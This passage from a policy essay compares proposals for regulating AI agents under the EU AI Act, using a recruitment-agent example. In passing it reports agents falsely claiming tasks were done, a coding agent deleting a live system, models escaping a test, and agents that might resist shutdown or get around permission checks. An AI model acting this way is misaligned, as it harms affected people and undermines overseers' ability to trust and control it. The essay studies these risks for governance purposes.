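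In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a compulsory oversight protocol for autonomous agents in high-risk uses, set out in the Act or in guidance. It would set minimum intervals between reviews, specify what reviewers must check, and require them to document the result. A monthly review might have found the scoring service in March, too late for applicant 117 but in time for the next applicants. Hacker and Holweg accept that people may be unable to monitor fast agents in real time, and expect partly automated monitoring to help.

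The main objection to guidance is that it can't create duties that the Act leaves out. For instance, the Act makes some deployers assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that this duty doesn't cover private employment systems. Guidance therefore can't extend it to the employer in the example. The reply is that guidance can be issued quickly, and the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

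### Twelve steps and an inventory

Nannini and colleagues address companies instead of lawmakers. They turn the Act and its neighbouring laws into twelve steps, numbered from 0 to 11:

0. Decide whether the product is an AI system, and how many systems it contains.
1. Identify the general-purpose model inside it and obtain the model's documentation.
2. Decide whether the system is high-risk, and record the reasons.
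3. Set up a quality management system.
4. Set up continuous risk management that covers fundamental rights.
5. Manage the data, including data that the agent generates while it works.
6. Build in logging, transparency and human oversight, and decide which actions need approval.
7. Enforce permission limits outside the model.
8. Check whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies.
9. List everything the agent can do to the outside world, the data it can reach, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect, and work out which other laws this triggers.
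10. Carry out the conformity assessment.
11. Monitor the agent after the sale and watch for drift.

For the inventory in step 9, the provider checks whether each tool in the agent's catalogue processes personal data, connects to a product covered by the EU's Data Act, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The recruitment vendor could do this for its three tools in an afternoon. The scoring service wasn't in the catalogue. If it had been, the vendor would have immediately noticed a data protection question.

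Nannini and colleagues want the inventory to be exhaustive, but they concede that an agent that discovers tools may already be using some outside the assessed catalogue. They say a provider doesn't have to solve this problem before the sale. By then, however, it must have identified the risk and documented how it reduces it, and it must be able to detect when its measures aren't enough.

That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't provide an exhaustive list of tools. A vendor could list the effects it permits instead, and enforce that list with the permission limits in step 7. If the agent can run code, the vendor must also isolate that code from the internet, or a script could bypass the list.

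The order of the steps is also odd for agents. The vendor classifies its system in step 2 but doesn't list what the agent can do until step 9, even though Nannini and colleagues say that an agent's regulatory position depends on its actions. A vendor whose agent has an open-ended toolset should make that list first.

These steps will be hard to carry out. Nannini and colleagues say that no ready-made product can manage permissions across hundreds of connected tools, and that the common frameworks for building agents don't yet produce records that satisfy Article 12. They also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed they hadn't. The vendor therefore can't base its records on the agent's own account and has to check what happened in the calendar and the mailbox.

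### The orchestration layer and a new class of agents

In their abstract, Hacker and Holweg call for shifting oversight towards the orchestration layer. This is the software, often itself a language model, that splits a task into parts and assigns them to agents or tools. It may also keep a shared memory, settle conflicts between the agents' results, retry failed steps and pause for human approval.

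The orchestration layer is an attractive target for regulation because many of an agent's decisions pass through it. In the recruitment example, a rule requiring the orchestration software to stop before contacting an unknown service would have covered the agent and all its sub-agents, whichever models they ran on. But none of the six proposals at the end of the paper regulates the layer itself.

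The closest idea is a new legal category of "GPAI (general-purpose AI) agents", which Hacker and Holweg consider and then put aside. Some agents might serve as a base for many products, as models do now. Their example is a "person evaluator" that customers could use in hiring, university admissions or medical triage. Whoever assembled such an agent would have duties similar to a model provider's, adapted to cover tool safety, limits on autonomy and the knock-on effects of long chains of actions.

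This would weaken the link between duties and stated purpose, and it would cover agents that the current rules miss. A company can build a capable agent on a small model whose training used too little computing power to trigger the model rules. A coding agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world isn't classed as high-risk, because no entry in Annex III covers it. Such agents can do a lot of damage. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service.

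Hacker and Holweg oppose the new category mainly because they think most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider already has duties. They add that another layer of rules would burden small companies, and that cybersecurity and liability law cover some of the remaining risk. They see "no major urgency" for reform, but want lawmakers to reconsider the question during the Act's scheduled review.

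The first argument is weak for open-ended toolsets, because finding the scoring service changed the recruitment agent's tools but not its model. Hacker and Holweg themselves write that an agent's risks depend more on its use and environment than on the model's architecture. The argument about cost is stronger, since a small vendor could end up with duties designed for the largest AI companies.

Hacker and Holweg propose two narrower changes to Article 25 instead of a new category. The first concerns products such as medical devices. If a doctor uses a general chatbot for diagnosis, the chatbot may not count as a medical device, because under EU case law that depends on what its manufacturer intended. They want the Act to make clear that the doctor has still created a high-risk system and become its provider.

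The second change would require model companies to help such new providers. The duty to cooperate now falls on the system's earlier provider, which may know little about how another company trained the model. But even with full access, few doctors or HR departments could assess a model's training data. Neither change helps when an agent drifts into a high-risk use without anyone choosing it.

### Beyond models and systems

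Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act regulates the wrong thing. It attaches duties to particular models and systems, but an agent's risks depend heavily on its surroundings, tools and permissions. When an agent gains access to something new, its risks can rise without any change in its provider's duties.

They also cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't clearly classify nearly 40%. The study was published in March 2023, before lawmakers had settled the Act's text, so the share may be lower now. But similar doubts remain for agents. For example, an agent that analyses leases might start evaluating evidence if a lease ends up in court, which could make it high-risk.

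One alternative is to regulate companies, which avoids the need to classify every system. Recent laws in California and New York place their main duties on large AI developers. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this leaves out capable agents from smaller companies, and the recruitment vendor could well be one of those companies.

These scholars would rather have regulators look at the environment in which agents act and draw on the laws that already govern it, such as contract, tort and financial law. They suggest this as a general direction and leave the details to future work. For the recruitment agent, it might mean rules for the operators of tool directories, who decide which services an agent can find.

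Gardhouse and colleagues also want regulators to have continuing insight into how agents behave. Regulators now rely mostly on reports that companies write before a product goes on sale. The paper's suggestion is to use the AI Office or another central body to pool the information already collected under the Act.

Pooling companies' logs could reveal patterns that no single company can see. If agents at 200 employers each called the same scoring service once, each employer would have one odd line in its log, but a regulator with all the logs would see 200 calls to the same service. The information collected under the present Act wouldn't be enough, because companies don't routinely send their logs to anyone. Requiring them to do so regularly would probably need new legislation, with strict limits on applicants' data.

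The AI Office would also need staff who can interpret the data. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a senior technical job there pays $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, a private organisation that tests AI models. They also find no clear plan for how the office will get the computing power it needs. They say better drafting alone won't solve the monitoring problem.

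### Rules for whole paths of action

Monitoring by a regulator would still usually come after the harm. Kaptein and colleagues would instead have software check each step before the agent takes it, in light of the steps already taken. Their proposal is for organisations that use agents, but a legislator could make such checks compulsory for high-risk systems.

Two of their example policies are enough to show how this works. Each gives a proposed step a score between 0 and 1:

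- Approval: the score is 1 if the step affects the outside world and the path so far contains no human approval. Otherwise it is 0.
- Data: if the step sends data outside, the score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read, divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise it is 0.

The software then combines the scores:

combined score = 1 − (1 − approval score) × (1 − data score)

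Suppose the employer rates cover letters 3 on a sensitivity scale from 0 to 5, and sets the software to stop and ask a person whenever the combined score is 0.7 or more. At 09:02:51 the agent is about to send 40 letters to the scoring service. No one has approved anything, so the approval score is 1. The data score is 3/5 = 0.6.

1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0.6) = 1

The software stops and asks HR-27 for approval. If HR-27 approves, the approval score falls to 0 and the combined score to 0.6, so the letters go out. If the agent had contacted the service before reading any sensitive data, the data score would have been 0.

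The approval policy in the example also has a flaw, because any earlier approval satisfies it. If HR-27 had approved a harmless calendar invitation at 09:01, the agent could have sent the letters two minutes later without asking. A legislator who based a law on the policy would have to require approval for the specific recipient and data.

Adding more policies creates a different problem. Twelve policies that each give a step a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72, so the software would stop the step even though each policy gave it a low score.

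The scores are supposed to be probabilities, but Kaptein and colleagues admit that nobody yet has the data to calibrate them, so a legal threshold of 0.7 would mean very little. They can fairly reply that most useful policies are yes-or-no rules, which need no calibration. The policies are also deterministic, so an inspector could use the records of 14 February to reproduce every decision the software made.

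An agent that can run code might get around the checks by contacting a service directly, and the software may see a script such as the ranking program as a single step without examining what is inside it. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that today's agents don't plan their way around the rules. That assumption looks less safe since OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026. (Two of the three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that is developing software of this kind, which the paper describes.)

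### Agency law

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses AI agents using the common law of agency and the economic theory of principal-agent problems. The common law of agency has for centuries governed people who act on another's behalf, and principal-agent theory studies what can go wrong when someone delegates work. Kolt also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents* with two others.

Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back, and whether it may pass work to other agents. HR-27's request for five interviews also left open what the agent could do to choose between 40 equally good people.

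One useful rule from agency law is that an agent's authority can end when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A software agent following this rule would stop and ask when a step goes beyond what the user probably had in mind.

The usual ways of controlling human agents work less well on AI agents. A fine or a prison sentence doesn't deter software that values neither money nor freedom. Kolt warns that an agent designed to value its own freedom might resist being shut down. Other AI agents could monitor it, but they may fail in the same ways.

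Kolt therefore proposes three principles for designing and regulating agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that an agent should take account of people other than its user. This matters to applicant 117, since an agent that was completely loyal to the employer could still treat applicants unfairly. Kolt compares this with trust law, which can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Visibility means more openness about how agents work, and liability means clear rules on who is responsible for harm.

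Eliza Mik, who reviewed a draft of Kolt's article for the online journal Jotwell in 2025, admires it but doubts that "loyalty" is the right word for software that may simply have a badly defined goal. Mik also asks when a tool becomes an actor, since separate rules for actors would need a clear line between the two. Kolt uses agency law mainly to analyse the problem, so the comparison can be useful even without that line.

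Desai and Riedl (2026) object more fundamentally to applying rules for humans to software. They use agency law to find the problems but want computer science to solve them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that the technical infrastructure between AI agents and developers already constrains the agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents.

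They are right that the vendor had more control over its agent than any employer has over a human recruiter, because the vendor could have switched off the tool directory. But it left the directory on. Technical control helps applicants only if somebody has a reason to use it, and liability could provide that reason.

### Certificates of authority

Hacker and Holweg propose that companies dealing with an agent be able to see what it is authorized to do. They start from contract law, under which a company may be liable for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares.

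Under their "traffic light" scheme, whoever uses an agent would choose a standard grade of authority for it. People would see the grade as a colour, and other software would read it from a certificate. For example, an airline's chatbot could be labelled as allowed to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts. Any discount it promised would then be void, because the customer would have known the limit. The law would also list transactions that agents may not conclude alone, or may conclude only with extra safeguards, perhaps including those above €1 million.

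The recruitment agent could have carried a certificate allowing it to book interviews but not to accept contracts with new suppliers. If the scoring service had ignored that limit, its terms wouldn't have bound the employer. But undisclosed limits wouldn't protect the employer against a service that had no reason to know of them. The certificate also wouldn't stop the agent from sending the letters, so the employer would still need to limit the agent's permissions.

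### Agent identifiers and registries

A certificate is useful only if the other side knows which agent it belongs to. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues examined agent identifiers along with live monitoring and activity logs. The EU's Code of Practice mentions such identifiers but, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, doesn't require them.

Kaptein and colleagues describe a registry that a single organisation could run. Each agent's entry lists its purpose, risk class, owner and tools, along with a hash of its definition, which changes whenever the definition does. Before each task, the software recalculates the hash and starts the task only if the hash still matches the one in the registry.

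This could help with reassessment. If the recruitment agent had added the scoring service to its permanent list of tools, the hash would have changed and somebody would have had to register the agent again before its next task. The change would then have had a recorded date and a person to examine it. But a single call to the service wouldn't change the agent's definition, so the registry wouldn't have recorded what happened on 14 February.

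A public registry would also need a rule for what counts as one agent. Yonathan Arbel and colleagues address this question in *How to Count AIs*, an article on individuation and liability. The vendor in the example has one product and 500 customers, and each copy can start sub-agents that exist for a few seconds. If the whole product had one registry number, the scoring service couldn't tell which employer was responsible. If each task had its own entry and every copy ran 20 tasks a day, the registry would grow by 10,000 entries a day.

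A layered identifier that names the company, the copy of the agent and the task seems more practical, and Singapore's framework already recommends linking each agent to a responsible person or department. Applicant 117 could use the identifier to find out whom to ask, but not whether anyone had authorised the scoring. Dishonest operators might also not register their agents. Services could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but that works only if most services do so.

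### The case for leaving the text alone

Some of these ideas may be out of date before legislators can adopt them, which is the best argument for the Act's technology-neutral wording. Nannini and colleagues defend that wording. Hacker and Holweg also prefer to amend existing laws, and consider the present framework workable for now.

The Act's history supports them. Its most technology-specific rules are the computing thresholds for general-purpose models, and Hacker and Holweg expect more and more capable models to fall below those thresholds as training becomes more efficient. A legal definition of "orchestration layer" could become outdated in the same way.

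But a neutral definition of an AI system doesn't make the rest of the Act neutral. Article 25 is based on the assumption that some company makes each change, which was fair for older software but is a poor fit for agents. Lawmakers could correct this without mentioning agents, for example by stating that a change a system makes by itself counts as a change by its provider. That rule would still make sense if the word "agent" fell out of use within ten years.

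The table compares the proposals. "Yes" means that a proposal would largely close the gap, if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Purpose | Roles | Records | Reassessment | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardhouse and Oueslati's questions for standards bodies and the AI Office | No | Partly, for model companies | Partly | No | No |
| Hacker and Holweg's oversight protocol | No | No | Partly | Partly, if reviewers notice new tools | Not necessarily |
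| Nannini and colleagues' twelve steps | Partly | No | Partly | Partly, through drift monitoring | No |
| A category of "GPAI agents" | Yes | Partly, but not for tool suppliers | No | No | Yes |
| Hacker and Holweg's changes to Article 25 | Partly, if someone chose the new use | Partly | No | No | Yes, though guidelines might do for the first |
| Gardhouse and colleagues' continuous monitoring | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Probably |
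| Kaptein and colleagues' path policies | Partly | No | Yes, within one organisation | Partly, by stopping new tools first | Only to make them compulsory |
| Kolt's three principles | No | Partly, through liability | Partly | No | Probably, for liability |
| Certificates of authority | No | Partly, for contracts | Partly | No | Yes |
| Identifiers and registries | No | Partly | Partly | Partly, for lasting changes | Only to make them compulsory |
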